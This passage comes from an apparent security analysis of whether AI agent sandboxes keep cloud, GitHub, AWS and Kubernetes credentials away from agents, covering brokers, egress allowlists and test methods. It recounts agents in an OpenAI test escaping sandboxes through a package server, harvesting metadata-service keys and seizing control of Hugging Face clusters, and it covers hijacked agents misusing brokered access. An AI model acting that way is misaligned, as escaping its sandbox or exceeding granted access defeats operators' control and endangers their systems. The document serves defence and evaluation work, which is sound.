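| Blocked metadata service | The route to the host's cloud role | The code can fetch temporary cloud keys |
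| Default-deny egress | Network routes that nobody has approved | The code can query internal services and send out secrets |
| Separate namespace | Permissions and secrets shared with other workloads in the same division of the cluster | A broad service account may be able to read those secrets |
| Separate cluster | Hosts and a control system shared with other workloads | An escape from one pod can endanger all of them |

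The July incident illustrates several of these rows. Hugging Face's pods were not agent sandboxes, but they also processed material from outsiders. Once OpenAI's agents could run code in one pod, they used its service account token to read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's cluster access tool, which listed about 54 clusters. In under 13 hours they went from one pod to administrative control in several clusters. InfoQ (2026) reports that they also started pods on 11 of Hugging Face's machines. The clusters were separate, but a credential available in one gave access to others, so the separation offered much less protection than one might expect.

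An agent in the same incident got the host's temporary cloud keys from the metadata service. The keys let it read information about that machine and pod, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets and for wider listings. Access to the metadata service was not blocked, but the keys' narrow permissions limited the damage. OpenAI had similar weaknesses. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, quotes OpenAI's conference talk, which says that agents obtained cloud credentials through the metadata service and exploited service accounts with too many permissions. Both companies have skilled engineers, so a vendor's general reputation is poor evidence that its settings are right.

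Vendors can have the cluster enforce such settings. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is a set of rules that a cluster checks before it creates a sandbox. It rejects any sandbox with a service account token, whether the token was added automatically or by hand. In the project's tests, the cluster software accepts the one compliant sandbox and rejects all 17 faulty ones. This is good evidence that the rules work as written, but none of the listed rules covers ordinary environment variables, so a sandbox could pass every check and still contain a cloud key.

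The policy's rule that keeps a sandbox off the host's own network does not always block the metadata service, although Kubernetes describes the rule as "effectively blocking" it. In many clusters, a pod with a separate network can still reach the service's address through the host. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* describes a safer managed version, which applies the same rule and adds a network policy that explicitly blocks the address.

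Customers cannot change Google's rules on gVisor, host networking and host paths. But a customer whose agent needs to use Google Cloud services through the pod's own identity has to reopen the route to the metadata service. The agent's code can then fetch a token for that identity, so running a product on Google's sandbox does not show that cloud credentials are out of the agent's reach.

### What each allowed destination adds

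Defaults for egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox, vary widely. Google's sandbox blocks private networks but permits the public internet, which protects internal services but does not stop an agent from sending out a stolen secret. METR, which evaluates AI models, blocks most outbound traffic by default. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes running test agents in pods that can reach only the cluster's address-lookup service and the other pods in the same sandbox, unless someone allows more.

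Most useful agents need more network access, so operators write an allowlist of approved destinations. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that operators judge each entry by what data could leave through it, and overlook what the destination itself can contact. An allowlist gives the agent "the reach of any destination it can take over". OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could contact a package server that downloaded software from the internet. The agents found a flaw that let them make the server fetch other addresses.

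GitLab published its account two weeks before OpenAI's full report, and it merges events that OpenAI later separated. GitLab presents a flaw in how the server renewed access tokens as part of the July escape, but OpenAI dates the agents' use of it to late June. In early July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make to the server, then resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

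This corrected timeline strengthens GitLab's argument, but it also affects which of GitLab's four remedies to trust. Blocking routes that clients never use is similar to what OpenAI had just done. Limiting where the package server can connect is more robust, since it does not depend on finding every flaw first. GitLab also recommends monitoring the server for unusual traffic and securing any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from that environment.

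For a claim about credentials, the agents' actions beyond the server matter more than their internet access. From the server's container, they gained control of a machine and then the cluster, and then obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store and cloud identity service. A search of the agents' own sandboxes would not have found those tokens. The incident shows that a current model can do this, which is relevant when a vendor says its agent "cannot" reach credentials, because that is a claim about ability. It doesn't show how often a commercial agent would try, because OpenAI had given these models hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that its products use.

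Allowlists are still worth having. When one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only after it exploited the package server. However, Anthropic notes that by default the proxy in sandbox-runtime checks the host name a program supplies without decrypting the traffic, so code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. An agent can also send data to any host on the list.

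### Agents whose tools are web services

Octopus Deploy, which makes software deployment tools, argues that the term "sandbox" has little meaning for many business agents. It distinguishes local agents, which work with one developer's files and credentials, from shared agents, which a company builds for a specific task and runs as a service. A shared agent acts only through its tools. These are ordinary web services, which companies already know how to secure with logins, permissions and network rules.

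An agent with a short, fixed list of tools, such as one that looks up orders and issues refunds, writes no code for a sandbox to contain. A buyer therefore learns more from each tool's permissions than from the type of sandbox.

The argument fails if one of the tools runs commands or code that the model writes. OpenAI says that needing to run commands and change files is a reason to use a sandbox, and Octopus itself cites Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service for running such code. Azure SRE Agent and Claude Managed Agents are shared agents in Octopus's sense, and both run commands. Ordinary web security may also be too weak if it assumes that internal callers are well behaved, an assumption that failed at OpenAI's package server. A vendor that says its agent needs no sandbox should be able to list every tool and show that none runs commands or code that the model writes.

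## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

An agent with no credentials in its sandbox still has to log in to GitHub, AWS or a cluster to do most infrastructure work. Vendors usually solve this with a credential broker, which keeps the real credential outside the sandbox while the agent's tools work with a placeholder. A broker prevents theft only if it controls where the real credential goes, and it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it provides.

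### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line client, to list a repository's open issues. The client checks for a token before it does anything, so the sandbox supplies a fake one. According to *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026), Google's hosted agent service uses the word "dummy" as the fake token.

The client puts the fake token in the request's login header and opens an encrypted connection to `api.github.com`. A broker can't read or change encrypted traffic that it only forwards, so it has to pose as GitHub. *Credential Bindings*, from the Kubernetes tool maker Lens, explains how this works in the company's sandboxes. Each sandbox creates its own certificate authority at startup. The authority can issue a certificate for any website, but only that sandbox trusts it. The proxy presents one of these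 certificates, the client accepts it as GitHub's, and the encrypted connection ends at the proxy.

The proxy then looks up the destination in its policy to determine whether to allow the request and which credential to attach. It writes the real token into the header, opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub, and forwards the request. GitHub returns the list of issues through the proxy.

A careful broker would also remove secrets from the reply. Lens doesn't describe such a step, and Microsoft was still testing one in August. The reply can even contain the login token, because some debugging websites send back a copy of each request, headers included. If a broker adds a token to a request for such a site, the agent can read the token in the reply. A broker therefore has to send each credential only to the service it is for, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*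 (2026) calls origin binding. The paper also requires that code in the sandbox cannot read the credential, and that the sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that the code could use instead.

A customer can undo origin binding with a careless setting. In Claude Managed Agents, according to Anthropic, the customer can let the proxy replace a placeholder only on requests to listed hosts, or on requests to any host the sandbox may contact. By default, the sandbox may contact almost the whole internet. If a customer kept that default and didn't restrict replacement to listed hosts, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would swap in the real key on the way.

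### What each broker checks

Docker's broker is a proxy that runs on the developer's own machine and mainly checks where a request is going. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy overwrites the login header of any request to a domain on the credential's list. For a GitHub token, that list has six domains, including the one for gists (snippets that users share). A hijacked agent can therefore use the token anywhere on GitHub that the token's permissions allow.

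Microsoft's design for Azure SRE Agent is much narrower. The placeholder is a handle that works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for pushing a branch to one repository does not allow changes to that repository's settings, or pushes to another repository or a public gist. Microsoft's reason is that a list of approved domains is not enough, because a thief would often send stolen data to sites the agent needs for its work.

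As described, this is the strictest of these designs. To enforce it, the proxy must either identify the operation each request performs or obtain a credential that permits only that operation. Microsoft does not explain how the proxy does this for each tool, and its own description is the only evidence for these limits.

Anthropic's original design for Managed Agents avoids the problem of interpreting web requests. The agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. A proxy receives the call with a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault, and contacts the service. Anthropic says the harness doesn't handle the credential either. The agent can use only the functions the MCP server offers, so if the server has no delete function, the agent can't directly delete anything through it.

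Anthropic has since added placeholders for the many useful programs that have no MCP server. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how a customer registers a key with a variable name and a list of approved domains. The sandbox receives a placeholder under that name, and the proxy attaches the real key at the network boundary. This works for most command-line tools that send their key in a web request. It also gives the agent more freedom, because the agent can send any request to an approved domain.

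*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent less freedom than any of these products do. Its broker performs the action itself, and the agent only chooses from actions that fit a fixed template. The broker can also run commands on remote machines over SSH, which a web proxy cannot handle. Jin and colleagues built a prototype, but their paper reports no results, only a plan for evaluating it.

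### How real credentials get in anyway

Some logins produce a new credential, which a broker has to intercept to keep the agent from reading it. In an OAuth login, for example, a person approves access on a website and the service sends back a token. Docker normally runs this login on the host, so the token stays there. But the author of a sandbox configuration can turn on a "passthrough" option that sends the real token into the sandbox. Docker also doesn't support brokered OAuth for third-party agents, and warns that logging in from inside the sandbox stores the real token there.

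In Docker's cloud version, a token stored this way can spread to other sandboxes. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* warns that files from an interactive login can end up in the templates and snapshots people use to create them. Two customers running the same Docker product can therefore differ in whether their agent holds a credential. A vendor that builds on Docker's sandbox should be able to state which login method it uses.

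The broker is also safer on a separate machine, or at least outside the agent's microVM. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs its broker as a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod. The sidecar holds keys for Anthropic, GitHub and Google Cloud, and limits the destination, size and rate of requests. This was a clear improvement, because an earlier audit had found credentials in startup scripts and configuration files that any user could read. But containers in a standard pod share a kernel, so an agent that escaped its container could reach every key in the sidecar.

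### The token in the Git remote

Anthropic stated that it wires each repository's token into the local Git remote, but readers could not tell from this whether an agent in Managed Agents could read the token. A remote is the saved address that Git uses to fetch and push code, and it can include a token in plain text, as in `https://user:TOKEN@github.com/org/repo`.

hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent security review, repeats that the tokens are embedded in the remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox has no way to access credentials. Both can't be literally true, and the review reports no test that would settle the matter.

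*Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers, gives the most direct explanation. The file appears to be Anthropic's own guidance, but this copy comes from a software package that a third party published, so it is weaker evidence than the same text on Anthropic's site would be. According to the file, the GitHub token never enters the container. Git commands go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. If so, the Git remote would work without containing the token.

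Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* does not establish whether the agent can read the GitHub token. It states that the API never returns the token, but this concerns only what the customer's own software receives. It also states that a customer can replace the token during a session, which fits a proxy well, but Anthropic could also replace the token by rewriting a file in the sandbox. For cloud sessions of Claude Code, a related product, Anthropic explicitly states that GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine and that a proxy attaches them to requests. Anthropic could plausibly use the same arrangement for both products.

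The token therefore probably stays out of the sandbox, but this conclusion relies on Anthropic's descriptions. Pluto Security (2026) examined a sandbox from the inside, including its environment variables and network controls, but reports no test of the Git remote. A customer could check this in a few minutes by attaching a test repository with a token that would do little harm if leaked, then searching the sandbox's files, variables and Git settings for the token's value.

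An agent can push code with a token it cannot read, so limits on what it can do with the token still matter. For Claude Code sessions that customers host themselves, Anthropic offers a Git proxy that supplies credentials only for the session's own repositories. An agent can push branches through the proxy but can't delete them or push tags. Anthropic warns that if the session can read another GitHub credential on the machine, Claude will bypass the proxy and contact GitHub directly. The restrictions then have no effect, even though the proxy is working correctly.

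None of this applies to customers who run the Managed Agents sandboxes themselves. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the service rejects attached GitHub repositories in that set-up, so these customers have to arrange their own Git login and check themselves what the agent can read.

### Why AWS needs a broker that can sign

A broker can replace a placeholder with a real GitHub token because the token is sent in the request. An AWS client instead uses its secret key to calculate a signature and sends the signature rather than the key. AWS repeats the calculation to check it. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* explains that a broker therefore cannot handle AWS by simple substitution. If the agent's software signs with a placeholder, the request contains a wrong signature and no placeholder to replace.

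The calculation uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. In AWS's standard method, Signature Version 4, the client first derives a signing key:

signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date), region), service), "aws4_request")

It then signs a summary of the request:

signature = HMAC(signing key, summary)

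The summary includes the time, the region, the service, and a hash that covers the request's method, path, selected headers and usually its body. AWS rejects the request if any of these parts changes after signing, so a broker that edits one has to sign the request again.

NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* gives an example in which an agent calls Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models:

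1. AWS's ordinary client library in the sandbox signs the request with the word "placeholder" as its key, and sends it to Bedrock's address in the `us-east-1` region.
2. The proxy ends the encrypted connection and checks the policy, which allows only POST requests to paths of the form `/model/*/invoke`.
3. The proxy deletes the useless signature. It takes the service name from the policy and the region from the address.
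4. It holds the request's body, calculates the body's hash, and signs the request with the real key.
5. It forwards the request, and AWS accepts the signature.

The library needs no changes, and the secret key stays outside the sandbox. But signing makes the broker more complicated. To sign a request body, NVIDIA's proxy has to store the whole body first, and it rejects any larger than 10 MiB. For larger uploads, it can leave the body out of the signature. It can't handle uploads in which the client signs each chunk separately.

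Aembit's broker, which serves ordinary software as well as agents, supports chunk signatures but not pre-signed URLs (links that contain their own signature). Aembit tells customers who need these links to generate them with credentials obtained outside the broker. For an agent, that could mean putting a real key back in the sandbox.

The policy in NVIDIA's example is narrow because Bedrock's path identifies the action. Other AWS services don't work this way. EC2, which provides virtual machines, can accept at the same path both requests to list machines and requests to delete them, with the action named in the body. A rule that checks only the method and path can't distinguish these requests. For such services, the limit has to come from the permissions of the AWS identity whose key the broker uses, so a buyer should ask to see both those permissions and the broker's policy.

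Lens says it obtains temporary keys for an AWS role and labels them with the agent's name, organisation and project, so that AWS's records show which agent made each call. It doesn't say where the requests are signed. Its claim that the agent never sees a secret implies that the proxy signs them, but the formats it lists for adding credentials are all fixed headers, which would not work for a normal AWS request. If Lens puts the temporary keys in the sandbox for signing, the agent possesses them.

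### Why a kubeconfig may need more than a new header

If a Kubernetes kubeconfig contains a token, a broker can insert it much as it would for GitHub. But many kubeconfigs contain a client certificate and a matching private key. The client proves it has the key by signing part of the exchange that sets up the encrypted connection. The key is never sent, so the broker has no header to fill in and must hold the key and connect to the cluster itself.

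In Lens's design, an agent that runs `kubectl get pods` uses a synthetic kubeconfig, which contains the proxy's address instead of the cluster's. Kubectl sends the proxy an ordinary request for the list of pods. The proxy checks its policy and opens its own connection to the cluster. On a developer's machine, the proxy authenticates with the client certificate from the developer's real kubeconfig. For hosted agents, Lens supplies the credentials. Lens also describes 60-second tokens that the proxy renews automatically.

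The proxy then adds impersonation headers, which name the agent and its team as the identity the cluster should use for the request. The cluster checks that the proxy is allowed to impersonate others, then decides whether the agent may list pods. An agent can therefore have read-only access even though the proxy uses an administrator's certificate, and the cluster's logs can record the agent's name.

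This arrangement is useful, but it gives the proxy a very powerful identity. An agent could add impersonation headers to its request and ask to act as an administrator, so the proxy has to remove them before adding the correct ones. Lens's description doesn't mention this step. Keeping the certificate's private key away from the agent is also especially important because Kubernetes can't revoke an individual client certificate, so a stolen one may work until it expires, often months later.

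An agent that cannot read the broker's key may still be able to obtain another credential, because AWS and Kubernetes can both issue new ones in reply to an ordinary request. One of NVIDIA's example policies gives an agent full access to AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary keys. If the broker's identity is allowed to request these keys, AWS returns them in its reply, and NVIDIA's proxy does not remove them. On a Kubernetes cluster, an agent with enough permissions can run `kubectl create token` or read a stored secret. A broker for infrastructure therefore needs either to block requests that return credentials or to use an identity that lacks permission to make them.

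Many other infrastructure logins don't use web requests. The proxy in Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, carries only web traffic, according to the company's *How agent identity works*. SSH and native database protocols cannot pass through it, so a team may be tempted, as with OpenShell, to put a real password in the sandbox.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

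Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the cloud consultancy KloudStax, raises the main objection to brokers in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He argues that a proxy "concentrates" an agent's authority rather than removing it. An attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't need to steal a key if the broker adds it to any request the agent makes. Security engineers call such a broker a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. An attacker who takes over the broker itself may get the credentials of every agent it serves.

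People can also misuse a broker without hijacking anything. hi120ki points out that anyone with access to a workspace's API key in Managed Agents can start a session with any vault in that workspace. If Alice stores her login for the document service Notion, Bob can start an agent that uses it to read her documents. Anthropic warns users about this when they save a credential. hi120ki recommends that only administrators have direct access to the vaults, and has published an interface through which other users can register their own credentials.

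Thakker's first remedy is to give each agent its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Microsoft follows a similar rule for Azure SRE Agent, where a user's role determines which tools and credentials the agent can use. Anthropic's Claude Tag instead uses its own accounts in a Slack channel and can do the same things whoever asks. This makes its behaviour predictable, but a junior employee in the channel can use access they don't have themselves, so administrators have to treat channel membership as a form of access control.

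*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tests a gateway that runs on a separate machine, verifies a signature on each user's message, and releases a credential only after checking that this user may perform this action. The models that Kodathala fully evaluated refused between 38% and 100% of attacks in eight scenarios without the gateway, and no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models when it was in place. In a simulated bank, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

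These results are strong for attacks in which an outsider pretends to have more authority, but they are less relevant to an engineer whose agent reads a poisoned log. In that case the injected instruction runs under the engineer's own authority, and Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway limits it only by that engineer's permissions. The gateway also has to be the agent's only route, because in tests where the agents kept their built-in shell and web tools, the model used those and never contacted the gateway.

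Narrow permissions are therefore the more important remedy for infrastructure agents. Thakker suggests separating permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, so that an agent can prepare a change to the servers but a person has to approve it. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent currently has about the same limits. It can read on its own, needs human approval for every change, and cannot delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but too blunt, and is building a system that would let low-risk changes proceed without approval.

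Short credential lifetimes help less against a hijacked agent than against a thief. A 60-second token is almost useless to someone who copies it, but Lens's proxy keeps renewing it, so a hijacked agent has access for as long as its session lasts. Microsoft's single-use handles have the same limitation, because the agent can start another tool call and receive another handle.

Brokers are still useful despite this objection. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas a hijacked agent has to send each request through the broker, where the operator can refuse it, record it or end the session. But the objection does mean that a complete answer from a vendor needs both proof that its agent can't read a key and a list of what the agent can do with it.

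### Keys that never leave the hardware

A broker still stores secrets that would work for anyone who copied them. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes replacing them with private keys that a security chip creates. The chip can sign with a key, but no software can export it. Passkeys, which people use to log in to websites, work similarly but require a human gesture for each login.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program controls the chip, and the agent asks that program for signatures. Each agent has a different key for each service. The harness reads the service's address from the live connection, so a hijacked agent can't obtain a signature for GitHub and use it elsewhere. A person signs a mandate that states which services and actions the key may be used for and when it expires. For risky actions, the person has to approve the specific request, possibly on their phone.

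An attacker who broke into this program would find no keys to copy. This is an advantage over both ordinary brokers and brokers that run in protected hardware but still handle reusable secrets. But the attacker might still be able to request signatures, and a hijacked agent can misuse anything the mandate allows. Ganesan accepts these risks and relies on narrow mandates and human approval to limit the damage.

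Existing services are the larger obstacle. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. For services that support nothing better, his design falls back on a broker. For cloud providers, it uses the hardware key to prove the agent's identity and obtain short-lived cloud credentials, but something must still keep those credentials away from the agent. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so for now a vendor that says its agents use infrastructure without holding credentials is almost certainly describing a broker.

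## Testing the claim from inside the sandbox

Most public evidence about credential brokers comes from the companies that sell them. Buyers can check part of it by running code in the agent's sandbox to look for credentials. The test is easy to run, but the value of a clean result depends on where the tester looked, which configuration they used, and whether the search would have found a credential that was there.

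### Where to look

A tester who controls the machine can open a shell in the sandbox. On a hosted service, the tester usually asks the agent to run a command, then reads the output in the session log. The raw output is better evidence than the agent's summary, which can be inaccurate.

Each search needs a positive control, a test known to succeed when protection is off. Without one, an empty result could mean either there is no credential or the search doesn't work.

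| Place | What to look for | A suitable positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Secrets under any name, including inside web addresses | A dummy key under an unexpected name |
| Files | Kubeconfigs, cloud keys, Git settings, `.env` files, mounted folders | A dummy kubeconfig in a mounted folder |
| Processes | Secrets in other programs' arguments, variables or readable memory | A test program started with a dummy key |
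| Metadata service | Temporary keys for the execution role | The same request from a sandbox with the route open |
| Network | Forbidden destinations that answer | A permitted destination, contacted by the same method |

The tester should repeat the searches while the agent's tools are running, since some tokens exist only during a call. The searches should print variable names, or short fingerprints of the values, because writing real secrets to a log would leak them.

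A model may refuse to take part in a test of its sandbox. When Pluto Security (2026) tried prompt injections on Claude Managed Agents, the model recognised and refused them. This is encouraging evidence about the model, but it doesn't show what the sandbox would have allowed if the model had complied.

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, avoids this problem by leaving the model out of the test. He designed a security system for agents and sent tool calls directly to the component that executes them, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in its default configuration and all of them in its strictest. Fokou wrote both the system and the evaluation, and most of the attacks did not try to find credentials, but the method would also work for a credential test.

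### Why an empty result needs a control

Network tests are especially easy to misread because a sandbox may block a connection by refusing it at once, letting it time out, or returning an error page. *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had* (Khan, 2026) found that Docker's proxy answers a forbidden web request with an ordinary "403" refusal, which the command-line client treats as a completed request and reports as a success. A script that checked only the client's exit code would therefore record a blocked destination as open. The opposite mistake, recording an open route as closed, is more dangerous. It can happen when the tester mistypes the address and the request times out.

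A good control is identical to the real test except that the protection is removed. To test whether a sandbox blocks the metadata service, for example, the tester needs a second sandbox on the same kind of cloud machine without the block, where the request should return credentials. A laptop would be useless as a control because it has no metadata service, so the request would fail there even without a block.

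Settings can also fail silently. For InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, published in November 2026, Mark Bartlett tried several ways of cutting an agent's network access on his own Linux machines. A standard system setting that is supposed to cut a program off from the network let everything through when he applied it to services run by an ordinary user. A firewall rule aimed at the agent also interfered with other users' connections. A configuration review might not have revealed the open network, and testing only forbidden connections would not have revealed the interference, so testers need to try both forbidden and legitimate connections.

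### The buyer's own configuration

A sandbox that exposes no credentials in a vendor's demonstration may expose some on a customer's machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the default settings let Codex's commands read most files that the user can read, because compilers and build tools need libraries from outside the repository. OpenAI acknowledges that configuration files containing API keys may therefore be readable. With the same sandbox settings, a test would find no keys on a fresh virtual machine but could find a production kubeconfig on an engineer's laptop. The default settings also disable network access for commands, so a command could not upload the file directly, but its output could still pass the contents to the model.

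Hosted products also vary between customers. In Managed Agents, developers choose the tools, network rules and mounted files for each deployment, and Pluto Security found no way for a company to impose a common baseline. By default, the agent gets all eight built-in tools and can run them without approval.

Docker's default network rules include broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services unrelated to AI. Docker also warns that if sandboxes share a store of agent instructions and scripts, one sandbox may be able to change what an agent in another sandbox later runs. Testing a single sandbox would not reveal this risk.

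A useful test needs the same image, mounted folders, cloud identity and network rules as the buyer's real deployment. The tester can replace the real secrets with dummy ones in the same places.

### Claude Managed Agents

Pluto Security examined Managed Agents in April 2026, when the service was in public beta. Its researchers created an agent, allowed its sandbox to contact only `api.github.com`, and had the agent run reconnaissance commands.

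The researchers found a credential in the sandbox's environment variables. All web traffic from the sandbox goes through Anthropic's proxy, and ten variables contained the proxy's address with a login token embedded in it. Any process in the sandbox could read the token, which was valid for four hours. The token also contained the customer's organisation identifier and a list of the hosts the sandbox could contact. When the researchers tried to use it from a different container, the proxy rejected it.

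This token is not an infrastructure credential, because it lets its holder send traffic through a proxy but not read or change cloud resources. Its presence is consistent with Anthropic's claim about the keys in its vault, though it would contradict a claim that the sandbox contains no credentials at all. A hijacked agent could also learn from the token where it could send stolen data.

The token listed six hosts that Pluto had not approved. They included a staging server, an error-reporting service and what appears to be Anthropic's internal package registry. The configuration that Anthropic returned to Pluto did not show them, so a customer who checked just the settings would have believed the sandbox could reach only one host. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server, so the registry deserves closer scrutiny. Pluto does not report testing whether an agent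 could misuse any of the six.

The researchers also tried to reach the metadata service, whose address the sandbox's settings exempted from the proxy. In theory, this exemption left a direct route to the cloud machine's credentials. Pluto's connection attempt left the container but got no reply, and the same happened with private network addresses. Pluto concludes that a filter outside the container drops this traffic. This is probably right, although Pluto reports no positive control, such as a direct connection to the proxy's own address, which the container must be able to reach. Pluto ran the test with restricted networking and does not report repeating it in the default, unrestricted mode.

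Pluto considers the vault the platform's strongest protection and reports that secrets stored there never enter the sandbox. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other findings. Pluto's commands confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and the standing instructions in its prompt. For the vault, Pluto explains how the proxy adds credentials and quotes Anthropic's engineering post, but does not describe storing a recognisable key in a vault and searching the sandbox for it. A customer could run this test with a dummy key, searching while the agent uses a tool that needs it.

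### Docker Sandboxes

Khan manages eight Kubernetes clusters for large companies and keeps credentials for them on a laptop. Khan tested version 0.31.1 of Docker's sandbox on a Mac to find out whether it would keep an agent away from those credentials. The agent repaired a faulty service on a small cluster inside the sandbox in under five minutes, calling Anthropic's API dozens of times. Khan then searched the environment variables and found no API key.

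This is good evidence that the model provider's key was not in those variables. The agent's calls succeeded, so a working key had been set up and the agent was using it. Khan also printed the proxy settings, and the proxy address contained no token, unlike the proxy address in Managed Agents.

Khan's search looked for lines containing words such as "secret", "token" and "password". It would almost certainly have missed the token in Managed Agents, which was in a variable named `HTTPS_PROXY`, because the line as Pluto printed it contained none of those words. Planting a dummy key under a similarly uninformative name would have exposed this weakness.

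Khan reports seven isolation probes and concludes that the boundary held "throughout" the session. But Khan ran the probes after the agent had finished, so they could not have detected a credential that was present only during a tool call. The seventh item summarizes what the agent could access and is not a separate test.

The probe for access to the host's clusters is the least informative. Khan tried to connect to port 6443 on `localhost`, where the Mac ran a small Kubernetes cluster, and the connection failed. But as Khan notes, `localhost` inside the sandbox means the sandbox itself, so the attempt would have failed even if the sandbox had an open route to the Mac. A control inside the sandbox, with a rule permitting access to the Mac, would have revealed this problem, but a control on the Mac would not, because the same command would have worked there. The probe also did not test access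 to Khan's eight company clusters, which run in Microsoft's cloud rather than on the Mac.

The most important result for a credential claim is in the process list, which Khan presents as evidence of isolation. It shows that Docker's default forwarding of the developer's SSH agent was running. Khan also probed 13 network endpoints and found that Docker's rules restrict host names but not ports, so the sandbox could connect to GitHub's SSH port. If the SSH agent held a GitHub key, the AI agent might have been able to log in with it, but Khan didn't test this. The probes looked mainly for credentials that the AI agent could read, and a search for secret values cannot find delegated use, in which the AI agent uses a key without reading it.

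### GitLab's missing sandbox

GitLab calls an automated agent task a "flow". Many flows run on a runner, a machine that carries out a project's build and test jobs. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, GitLab wraps each of these flows in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime only if the runtime is installed in the job's container image and the runner lets it create the isolation it needs. Otherwise, the flow runs without the sandbox by default.

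The agent may then complete its task normally, and the job log contains a warning. But GitLab's network rules no longer apply, so the agent can contact any destination that the runner can. GitLab says that if a custom image lacks the runtime, the flow can also access the whole file system. A buyer could configure the network rules correctly and watch the agent work for weeks while it runs without a sandbox.

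GitLab recommends checking the rules with a flow that prints its own evidence. This is sensible because the evidence comes from the buyer's own runner, image and settings. The log also shows whether the sandbox started, which the buyer needs to know before interpreting any other result. But the evidence covers only one run, so if one of a company's runners can't create the sandbox, a test on another will not reveal it.

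GitLab 19.6 added an option to stop flows when the sandbox is unavailable. Administrators can require it for every project, and a project's configuration file can't turn it off. The option checks for a command called `srt`, which starts the sandbox. A project with its own container image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab warns that it cannot guarantee isolation there.

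Setup scripts create a separate risk. They install software before the agent starts, and they run outside the sandbox. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* lists the secrets available to them:

- the access token of the user who started the flow, under two names
- a password for Git
- a token for GitLab's agent service

Someone who can change the setup script can therefore run commands with another user's token. GitLab reads the configuration file only from the project's main branch and advises customers to require a security reviewer to approve changes to it. The review also matters because a hijacked agent that can propose code changes could propose changing this file.

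GitLab says that only the variables needed for its platform and for Git are accessible inside the sandbox. Git usually needs a login, so this leaves open whether the agent can read the Git password. The default file rules stop the agent from reading the SSH key directory, but GitLab lists no such rule for kubeconfigs or AWS credential files, so the agent may be able to read any that are in the job's environment. A flow that prints variable names and checks for these files could answer both questions.

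Ordinary tasks can reveal faults that a checklist misses. GitLab's development ticket *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* began with an agent that couldn't copy a repository into the temporary directory. While investigating, GitLab's developers noted that the agent could write to the sandbox's own settings file. GitLab's current documentation lists the directory for those settings as write-protected.

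### Checks at every start

OpenParallax, the open-source agent Fokou built to demonstrate his design, instead will not start if its sandbox fails any of four tests. At each launch, the process that runs the conversation with the model tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised network address, and access the separate process that carries out tool calls. The sandbox should block all four attempts. OpenParallax records the results in an audit log.

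These checks run on the user's own machine with its current settings and run again after every update, so they are better evidence of continued isolation than a single outside examination. A vendor of hosted agents could run similar checks in every new sandbox and give customers the results.

Fokou's checks would not establish that an agent has no credentials. None of the four checks looks for credentials, so a process with a cloud key in an environment variable would pass them all. OpenParallax passes the model's process a token this way, although the token only authenticates it to the process that runs the tools. Shell commands that the model requests run through the trusted process after a validator approves them. The checks don't examine that process, so they don't show which files an approved command could read.

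The network check can also pass by mistake if the computer is offline at startup, because the forbidden connection then fails whether or not the sandbox would have blocked it. Fokou describes no positive control for this. Trying to read a known host file is a better check because the tester can be sure the file exists.

### How much 300 clean runs prove

Testers can put a number on a series of clean results, but only under strict conditions. Suppose an agent obtains a credential in a fixed share p of its sessions, and that each session is independent of the others. The probability that n sessions all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

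p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

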